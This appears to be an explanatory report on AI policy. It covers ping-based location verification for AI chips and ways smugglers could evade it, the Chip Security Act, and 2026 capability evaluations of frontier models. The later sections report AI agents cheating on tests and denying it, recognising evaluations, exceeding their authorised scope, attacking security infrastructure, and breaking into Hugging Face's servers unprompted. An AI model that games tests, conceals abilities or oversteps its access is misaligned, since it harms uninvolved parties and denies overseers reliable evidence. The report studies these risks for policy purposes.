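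Delaying a chip's reply doesn't help a smuggler pass the test, because a longer delay only widens the range of places the chip could be. No two points on Earth are more than about 20,000 km apart, so a reply that takes 200 milliseconds could have come from anywhere. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out that such a wide range is itself suspicious. Using several landmarks narrows the range, because each reply time defines a circle around a landmark and the chip must be inside all the circles.

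### Detours, distant servers and stolen keys

Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest path. A data centre 100 km from a landmark may connect to it through an exchange in another country, in which case an honest operator can't show that its chips are close. Repeating the test and keeping the fastest response removes delays caused by congestion, but not those caused by the route.

If the verifier corrects for detours by assuming that signals cover only 100 km per millisecond, it may conclude that a chip is closer than it is. It would take a 10-millisecond response to mean that the chip is within 500 km, but a smuggler with a direct private cable could respond in that time from 1,000 km away. Avellar and Grunewald list such cables among the ways to evade the method. Using the physical limit on signal speed prevents this error but makes more results inconclusive.

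The landmarks also have to be close to the chips. A landmark 1,500 km from a data centre can never show that the chips are less than 1,500 km away. Hanoi is roughly 150 km from the Chinese border, so a landmark there could rule out China only if the chip answered within about 1.5 milliseconds. Each millisecond the chip takes to sign the challenge adds 100 km to the calculated distance, unless the verifier knows the minimum signing time and subtracts it.

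A denser network costs more, though the sums are small for an industry of this size. In 2024, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* estimated that setup and several years of maintenance would cost under $1 million. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, this assumed several dozen landmarks. Avellar and Grunewald allow up to $1 million for the chips' new firmware (the built-in software that controls them) and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers.

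The most serious weakness is that a smuggler could extract the chip's key. The smuggler could then move the chip to China and leave an ordinary computer in Malaysia, which would use the key to sign each challenge and pass the test. Without the key, the computer would have to forward each challenge to China for a signature, and the delay would reveal that the chip had moved.

Extracting a chip's key is difficult but may be possible. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) notes that Nvidia did not design its chips' protected area to withstand advanced physical attacks. Possible tools include focused ion beams and laser scanning microscopes. Each chip has a different key, so a smuggler would have to repeat the work for every chip. That may be worthwhile for a few chips, but it is a heavy burden for someone filling a data centre. Foundation for American Innovation's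 *The Chip Security Act* relies on this difference of scale when it calls the method a strong deterrent to large projects. It concedes that tamper-proof hardware would be harder to fool than software.

Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by tiny manufacturing differences instead of keys. Their program makes the parts of a chip race to increase a shared counter. The order in which the parts reach it varies from chip to chip and serves as a fingerprint. Before the sale, the manufacturer would record each chip's fingerprints for many starting numbers. The landmark would later send the chip one of those numbers and compare the result with the record.

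In a test on 24 Nvidia H200 chips, the program identified the right chip 98.8% of the time from one run, and every time from the better of two runs. But 24 chips is a very small sample, and Tee and Happel have not yet established that the fingerprints survive transport, restarts and temperature changes. Timing is also a problem. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so a smuggler who made the program run 1% faster would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide a move of 2,900 km. The fingerprint may therefore work better for checking a chip's identity than as part of the timed answer.

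Finally, a chip can respond only when it is running and connected, so the method can't detect diversion during shipping or storage, when many thefts take place. US authorities have hidden tracking devices in shipments, but only in selected high-risk ones, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

A smuggler can also leave a chip disconnected permanently. A missing response is a useful clue only if BIS has a register of the chips that should respond. Ordinary breakdowns would explain few missing responses. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a data centre with 2,000 chips would replace about nine a year, so its operator would have trouble explaining why 200 had stopped responding.

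### Pings compared with inspections

*Tracking AI Chips*, a 2026 report by Feldgoise and his CSET colleagues Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compares five families of methods: physical inspections, inspections of chips sent in by mail, video inspections, inventory management software, and geolocation. Geolocation includes satellite positioning (GPS), inference from the networks a chip connects to, and pings.

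The 2024 IAPS paper required a location method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. Every other method fell short on security, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability. GPS is much more precise than a ping, but the paper considers it easier to fake, and export enforcement needs to know a chip's country more than its exact address.

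To compare the two remaining methods, the CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios and estimated how much each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings, but nobody yet has data from a working system. Feldgoise himself says that pings have "serious limitations". He expects any verification method to produce leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs, but thinks it is impossible to know how much smuggling it would deter. CSET's *Export Controls* page therefore recommends combining pings with a small number of physical inspections.

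Avellar and Grunewald also favour a layered approach, starting with pings and reserving visits for risky exports or anomalies. But they disagree with CSET about having owners send chips in. They propose that BIS pick serial numbers at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. A chip in China would be unlikely to arrive in time.

| Method | Effectiveness according to Avellar and Grunewald | CSET's verdict in Tavenner | How a smuggler might defeat it |
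|---|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | High | Meets all four criteria | Dummy servers and false labels |
| Sending in chips | High | Falls short on security | Swapped serial numbers or replicas |
| Video inspection | Medium | Falls short on security | Staged or AI-generated video |
| Ping | High | Meets all four criteria | Extracted keys or a compromised landmark |

The disagreement may be smaller than it appears in the table. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that embassy staff would need training to recognise replicas and the programme would be a significant administrative burden. A thorough check of the returned chip, including a test of its key, would address some of the security concern.

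A 2026 US indictment accuses three men linked to Super Micro of shipping servers to China and setting up non-working copies in their place to deceive inspectors, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. According to the indictment, one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should check that the equipment works, and suggest that a powered-on chip could confirm its identity with its key. This check would use the same signature as a ping but would not rely on the network.

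### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's own tool

Delay-based verification first appeared in a US rule as an option, in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* describes an authorisation for foreign data centres that required evidence that chips had not left the intended country and listed delay-based verification as one way to provide it. The government never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

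Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster backed a matching bill in the House. Two months later, the White House's AI Action Plan called on the government to explore location verification. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the House bill unanimously in March 2026.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main provision of the committee's text, which gives the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. The mechanism must, "to the maximum extent practicable", allow reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. Periodic inspections would qualify, so the text does not require pings. A July 2025 draft published by the House Rules Committee also accepts periodic certifications by American companies that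 keep secure control of their chips.

Rehman objects that periodic inspections are not necessarily unannounced. The Super Micro case supports her objection, since a smuggler with enough warning can install dummies. The Commerce Department could close this gap by adopting CSET's recommendation to accept all methods that meet the four criteria and no others. The bill lets the department decide whether to do so.

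The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its requirements new, unproven and potentially infeasible. But according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), Foster told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had said privately, in technical discussions, that of course they could track the chips. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm Foster's account.

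Other evidence suggested that Nvidia could locate its chips. Researchers had already built a basic prototype on the H100. In December 2025, TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported that Nvidia had privately demonstrated software that estimated a chip's location from communication delays between the chip and Nvidia's servers. The company released this as an optional service called Fleet Intelligence, which also monitors the condition of a customer's chips. It was therefore inaccurate to call the basic technique "infeasible", though the association had better grounds for calling it unproven at scale.

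Interest in the bill grew in November 2026, when Nvidia came under scrutiny for its dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore customer that US authorities were investigating for alleged smuggling. Megaspeed says it complies with export law. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the tool is free and monitors more than 100,000 chips. That is a small fraction of the tens of millions that Nvidia says are in use in approved countries.

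CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026) reports that the software tool collects a chip's power use, temperature, configuration and network delay, signs the data with a certificate built into the chip, and sends them to Nvidia. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* adds that the results are for Commerce Department audits, and that Nvidia will check customers' sites after delivery.

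The tool provides better evidence if the landmark measures the delay. If the customer's computer measures it, a dishonest customer might falsify the number before the chip signs it, and the signature would then prove which chip sent the report but not that the report is true. The government would also be relying on a company that profits from the sales being checked, unless BIS or an independent auditor runs some of the landmarks.

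On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. Eastland reported that Scott was the last lawmaker who had to consent, and that leaders of both chambers had already agreed. The final text was due within days. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, as they have every year for half a century.

According to Eastland, the Act would require either location tracking or inventory monitoring that can prevent diversion. CSET found that inventory software was not secure enough, so the Act's effect depends heavily on the standard the Commerce Department sets once the bill becomes law.

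### Privacy and foreign trust

Critics worry that chips which report their location could report other things too. The Center for AI Safety, which campaigns for the bill, replies that ping software would reveal only a chip's approximate region, not the models or data on it, and that companies such as Nvidia already collect far more from their customers. This argument is convincing for software that only pings, but less so for Fleet Intelligence, which also collects data on power use and temperature.

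Lava's discovery shows how such data can leak. Lava examined a different Nvidia monitoring tool and found that anyone who located an exposed copy could read the chips' models and identifiers without a password. Nvidia has since fixed another flaw Lava found, which let an attacker crash the tool. Regulators could reduce the risk by requiring only a signed answer to a challenge and letting customers decide whether to use other monitoring.

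The Chinese government has raised a related fear that chips could contain back doors. In July 2025 it summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip then intended for the Chinese market. Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025) reported that American plans for location tracking were among the subjects. Nvidia denies that its chips have back doors, and the Chip Security Act would not let anyone disable a chip remotely.

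But Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require every advanced chip to verify a licence before connecting. Foreign buyers therefore have some reason to see location checks as a first step towards remote control of the hardware they own.

CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether tracking would preserve global trust in American technology, and whether controls built into chips can replace enforcement by institutions. Buyers who distrust tracked chips might turn to Chinese suppliers. Nobody has measured this effect, and tracking could instead attract buyers if verification makes licences easier to get. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American reseller with customers in Malaysia, told Martin he feared the new US rules could end up "vilifying an entire region". He also said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped customers get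 approval.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues more broadly that smugglers and better algorithms will defeat any single point of control. Supporters of pings mostly accept that determined smugglers will evade them. Avellar and Grunewald consider a method useful if it makes evasion more expensive, and BIS already works by disrupting large smuggling networks because it cannot stop every shipment.

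### Rented chips

A Chinese company can use a chip it doesn't possess by renting it. *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, published in Tech Policy Press, gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might serve an American company or might belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. A ping gives the same result in both cases, however accurate it is. The article also argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale, but the low cost estimates make that doubtful.

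The Commerce Department addressed renting in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Suppliers now need a licence if they know their chips are going to a data centre that will give a company from China, Macau or another embargoed country access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. For an H100 that is about 989 × 16, or 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a figure of 750.

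At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s could still perform the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of DeepSeek-V3's main training run in a little over four months. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the count covers one data centre, or several that share computing resources or workloads. A company that rents smaller amounts from unconnected data centres may therefore stay below the threshold, although it would struggle to train one large model across them.

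The rule also applies to chips that are already installed. Data centres already serving such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely routes for diversion, now need a licence too. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports.

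Enforcement relies on paperwork. Suppliers must ask data centres about their customers, and data centres must find out who owns those customers. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), if a data centre refuses to provide the information, the law presumes that the supplier knew of a forbidden use. This discourages wilful ignorance, but a customer with a well-hidden Chinese owner can still give false answers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest auditing how much capacity cloud companies provide to each customer, and they rate such audits as moderately effective. Monitoring what the chips compute would be a more direct check, but it raises its own technical problems.

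The rule's legal basis is also uncertain. According to WilmerHale, BIS had previously advised that its regulations did not cover selling computing capacity, because the seller ships nothing to the user. BIS had supported a separate bill to give it the power to regulate such sales, apparently believing it needed one. Nvidia has said it will follow the rule worldwide and has asked Congress to put it into law.

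## Testing Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra against danger thresholds

Compute thresholds and export controls regulate the inputs to AI, while developers' safety frameworks depend on what a model can do. The most informative tests of this so far date from 2026 and cover Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, two groups of models that are unusually good at breaking into computer systems.

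### Capability thresholds and the safeguards attached to them

A capability threshold describes an ability dangerous enough to need special precautions. Safeguards for a model that reaches the threshold may include filters that block dangerous requests, limits on who can use the model, and stronger protection for its weights.

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. For cybersecurity it has two levels, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it reaches Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

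- without human help, it can find flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and write working zero-day exploits for them
- given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish

A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. The owners of a hardened system have deliberately strengthened its defences. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also requires them during development, because such a model could do damage before anyone outside the company has used it.

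Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known types of weapon. CB-2 covers help with novel weapons that could do far more damage. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but acknowledged in its system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. These statements are compatible only if evaluators can distinguish significant help from the kind of help that makes a novel weapon possible.

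Unlike a compute threshold, a capability threshold describes the danger itself, but it uses vague words such as "many", "hardened" and "significantly", so evaluators have to decide how much evidence is enough.

### How an evaluation works

Evaluators start with a threat model, an account of who might do harm and which part of the work the AI would make easier. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) considered an attacker who has already got into a company's network and wants to use an AI to take over the rest.

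The evaluators then need tasks that resemble this threat. The simplest are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden text. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, no model could complete the expert-level challenges before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of them. Because each challenge tests only one skill, while a real attack combines many, AISI also built a simulated company network (a cyber range) called The Last Ones, which takes 32 steps to take over. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to do this.

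Evaluators next try to draw out everything the model can do, a step called elicitation. They connect the model to a scaffold, a program that lets it run commands and read the results, and give it a budget of tokens. They often ask the developer to disable the model's safeguards, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model can do the task. The size of the budget strongly affects the results. AISI allowed 100 million tokens per attempt on The Last Ones, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit.

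AISI caps models at 2.5 million tokens on a separate set of shorter tasks so that it can compare them over time. It acknowledges in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that this cap and a simple scaffold lead it to underestimate what models can do. Without the cap, the best models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate the task length at which they begin to fail.

Evaluators also repeat each test, because the same model may take a different route every time. Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. The average number of steps shows progress even among models that never finish, though some steps may be much harder than others.

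Finally, the evaluators have to infer a risk from the score. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had gained access to them. It would not say whether the model could defeat a well-defended network, because the test range had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms.

### What 3 completions in 10 attempts show

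Ten attempts are few, so the model's true success rate on the range could be well above or below 30%. If p is the true rate and the attempts are independent, the ends of the exact 95% confidence interval are the values of p that solve these equations:

P(3 or more completions in 10) = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.07

P(3 or fewer completions in 10) = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.65

The same calculation for AISI's other published results gives these intervals:

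| Model | Cyber range | Completed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

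One genuine completion shows that a model can take over the simulated network. The exact success rate matters less, because an attacker can try again. At a 7% success rate, ten attempts give about a 50% chance of at least one success, and at 30% the chance is 97%. However, a real defender might notice the first attempt and block the rest.

The results are much weaker evidence for ranking models. GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview have the same score but could differ widely in ability. Even the rise from 3 to 6 completions between the two versions of Mythos Preview could be luck. Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples, gives a p-value of 0.37, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. Cooling Tower, a range focused on industrial control systems, gave AISI better evidence of improvement, because the newer version completed it and the earlier one could not.

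Failures are harder to interpret than successes. A model that fails all ten attempts could still have a true success rate of 31%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. Bringing that upper end below 5% would take 72 failures in a row, and the result would apply only to the range, scaffold and token budget tested.

### A harder range falls on the first try

AISI published its newest cyber results, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, on 1 December 2026. The paper describes a range with stronger security and, unlike The Last Ones, no deliberately planted way in. AISI spent five months building it. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity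 test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's hardened cyber range in every run they completed, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The models received the goal and an administrator's password hash (a scrambled form of the password that an attacker can reuse), but no hints. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At $168 a run, 72 attempts would cost about $12,000, so cost is not a good reason to stop at ten attempts.

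Several features of the test made it easier than a real attack. A misconfigured router let the models reach internal services from the start, though without login credentials. AISI acknowledged that the models therefore began from "a position of assumed compromise" (quoted in Mathur, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*). AISI had also turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, and no security team was watching. The network was small, with no real users or cloud services.

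AISI calls the results a minimum, because a larger budget, a better scaffold or a human guide could improve them. That is reasonable for this particular network, but the models might do worse against a company with an alert security team. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC's Peter Haigh said the results do not prove that AI can reliably breach any hardened organisation. He did think the newest models could probably compromise some British organisations unaided, and expected models with downloadable weights to have the same ability during 2027.

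AISI's failed prediction also shows the risk of basing a rule on a test. Zero Energy clearly separated GPT-5.6 Sol from its successors, but it can only show whether the next model improves on GPT-6.2 Astra in speed and cost. AISI plans a version with stronger isolation between its parts and separate starting points inside and outside the network.

### From test results to decisions at OpenAI

In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it classified as High for cybersecurity, a classification it made as a precaution. On 7 August it announced that it could not "rule out" that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level. It had only a few days of preliminary test results and expert opinions, but it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent that carries out tasks on its own.

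OpenAI had another reason for caution besides the evaluation. In July its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks as a result. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the break-in and the preliminary evidence about Astra as reasons to strengthen safeguards. It is hard to say how much OpenAI would have delayed because of the evaluation results alone.

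On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra as Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) sets out the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026 in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra scored 39.0% on this version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The score may have dropped because Astra had seen answers to the original test, because the new flaws were harder, or both. Even so, Astra discovered and used two previously unknown flaws during the new test.

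OpenAI's experts also directed Astra to attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built a browser attack that ran commands on the host computer when someone opened a web page file. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

A strict reader of the framework could object that one browser and one operating system are not "many" critical systems. An outside test by the security firm Irregular also left some doubt. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on attacks against real software and hardware. The success rate rose from 14% with Sol to 63% with Astra on Easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on Medium and from 17% to 39% on Hard, but neither model solved an Elite one. The difficulty labels look rough, since Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones.

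Three months later, Zero Energy supported the designation. The models took over a hardened network when given only a general goal, which is close to the second condition for Critical. CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports that the models' behaviour, including the tools they built for themselves, was consistent with OpenAI's rating. The unintended starting access weakens this evidence, but OpenAI would have been wrong to wait for such evidence before making the designation.

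Because of the designation, OpenAI had to run more tests to show that its safeguards worked. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker can rephrase a refused request many times, so OpenAI also relies on automated filters and account monitoring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company judged this sufficient and released Astra on 3 September, with the most advanced cyber functions limited to a small group.

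On 28 September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because, in internal alignment tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope its users authorised. Alignment tests examine what a model tends to do rather than what it can do.

Earlier that month OpenAI had described GPT-6 Astra as its most aligned model. In a test based on the Hugging Face break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol had tried to attack the surrounding security infrastructure in 56% of runs, while GPT-6 Astra never did. But GPT-6 Astra's good results were a poor guide to how the next version would behave. Developers therefore have to repeat alignment tests for each version, even one that is only slightly more capable than the last. OpenAI later released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

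### Cheating, faulty tasks and models that recognise a test

OpenAI's framework also has a Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, and this was harder to test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures progress towards it with a "time horizon". METR's researchers introduced this in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) as the time that humans typically need for tasks a model completes half the time. They estimate it by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures:

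P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon (the value of t at which its chance of success is one half), and b determines how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer.

In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to estimate h for GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the model cheated more than any public model it had tested in the same way. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

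- with cheating counted as failure, 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40 hours)
- with cheating attempts discarded, 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours)
- with cheating counted as success, more than 270 hours

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. If time horizons double every four months, as METR's earlier results suggested, that difference is about a year and a half of progress. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the lowest figure would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos.

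Each scoring rule has a flaw. A model that cheats might have solved the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success gives credit for a different skill, finding holes in a test environment, though that skill is relevant to security. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded, from the long-term trend and other test scores that OpenAI supplied, that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement.

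More than one company's models cheat. In July, AISI tested five frontier models for cheating on cyber tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

Sometimes a low score reflects a faulty test. SWE-bench Verified, long a standard measure of coding ability, tests whether models can repair real software. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of its problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of these, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. A model could therefore lose marks for correct repairs, or pass by having memorised the expected answers. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, has flawed tasks as well.

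A further difficulty is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. In one experimental training run, the measured rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. A model that recognises a test could hide an ability or behave better than usual. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment, and warned that if future models show fewer bad tendencies, it may be because they have learned to avoid detection. A bad result in an alignment test is therefore more informative than a good one. OpenAI had solid grounds for shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, but GPT-6 Astra's perfect record in the simulated break-in deserves less confidence.

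### From test scores to real harm

Even a sound score may be a poor guide to harm outside the test. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) provides the best direct evidence, from a trial that randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work with either the internet alone or the internet and AI models from mid-2025. The tasks together resembled the steps for producing a virus from its genetic material. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

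These percentages correspond to about 4 of 77 people and 5 of 76. A rough 95% interval for the effect of AI runs from 9 percentage points lower to 6 points higher, so the trial doesn't rule out that AI nearly doubled the completion rate. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into capable virologists, but it can't show that they gave no help. It also provides little evidence about the skilled teams that matter for Anthropic's CB-2. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial with models from 2026, which are considerably stronger.

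A similar dispute exists over AI research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that models do much worse on real research work than METR's charts imply. Test designers prefer tasks that a computer can mark, and real work is messier. In its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR has tried to close this gap with longer and more open-ended tasks. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful, although progress on tasks with clear answers remained exponential.

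The alternative is to measure the effect directly. METR spent August to October inside Anthropic, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's index of test results, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but considered that share very uncertain.

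Anthropic's framework includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. In a comment that thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's Ajeya Cotra wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed it. This evidence bears more directly on the threshold than any time horizon does, but outsiders can't examine most of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. The index also consists of easily checked tasks, so it may exaggerate the improvement, in the way Naam describes.

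### Whether evaluations can support rules

These weaknesses give some reason to think that evaluation cannot yet support binding rules. If a law allowed a developer to release any model that passed a danger test, the result could depend on how the evaluator scored cheating or how many tokens the model was allowed to use. A pass could also mean that nobody had found the right prompt, or that the model had recognised the test. The developer would have a strong incentive to stop testing once the model passed.

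A precautionary rule would depend less on the tests. It would require safeguards unless the developer can show that a model is below the threshold, which is roughly how OpenAI treated Astra in August. Most errors in capability testing would then matter less because they understate what a model can do. Weak elicitation and small budgets hide abilities, while a single genuine success is enough to reveal one. False alarms would still disrupt users. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. But a few weeks' delay and some interrupted tasks seem acceptable for a model that can take over a hardened network for $168.

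The evidence from 2026 favours precautionary rules, at least in cybersecurity, where evaluators can watch a model carry out an attack in a simulation. Biological risks are harder to test because an equivalent demonstration would involve making a weapon, so evaluators have to rely on written tests and trials with harmless substitutes.

A precautionary threshold will no longer separate one model from another if the tests become too easy for every leading model, because developers will be unable to rule out danger for any of them. Safety then depends on whether the safeguards work, and the evidence for that also comes from tests. Lifting a safeguard also requires proof that a model lacks a dangerous ability or a bad tendency, which is what current evaluations are worst at providing.

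Someone also has to hold the developer to its framework. OpenAI wrote the Critical threshold, ran most of the tests and interpreted the results. California's SB 53 requires some developers to publish a framework but lets them choose their own thresholds. METR now favours assessing companies as well as models. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes regularly studying developers' internal incidents and whether their agents could do serious harm without being caught. Such assessments depend on how much access the companies grant.

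The timing of tests also needs to change. Mythos Preview's stronger results in AISI's second round came from a newer version of the model that had no new public release. A rule that requires evaluation only before release would miss such changes, and would not cover a dangerous model that a company is already using internally.

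## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and the containment of tests

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for AI developers. OpenAI had not told them to do this. The test was meant to find out how dangerous OpenAI's models were, but it harmed a company that had no part in it.

### What OpenAI was testing

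The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves the attack worked. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI identifies two models: GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use, and an internal research model of similar size, trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. For the test, OpenAI had switched off the filters that block dangerous requests from customers.

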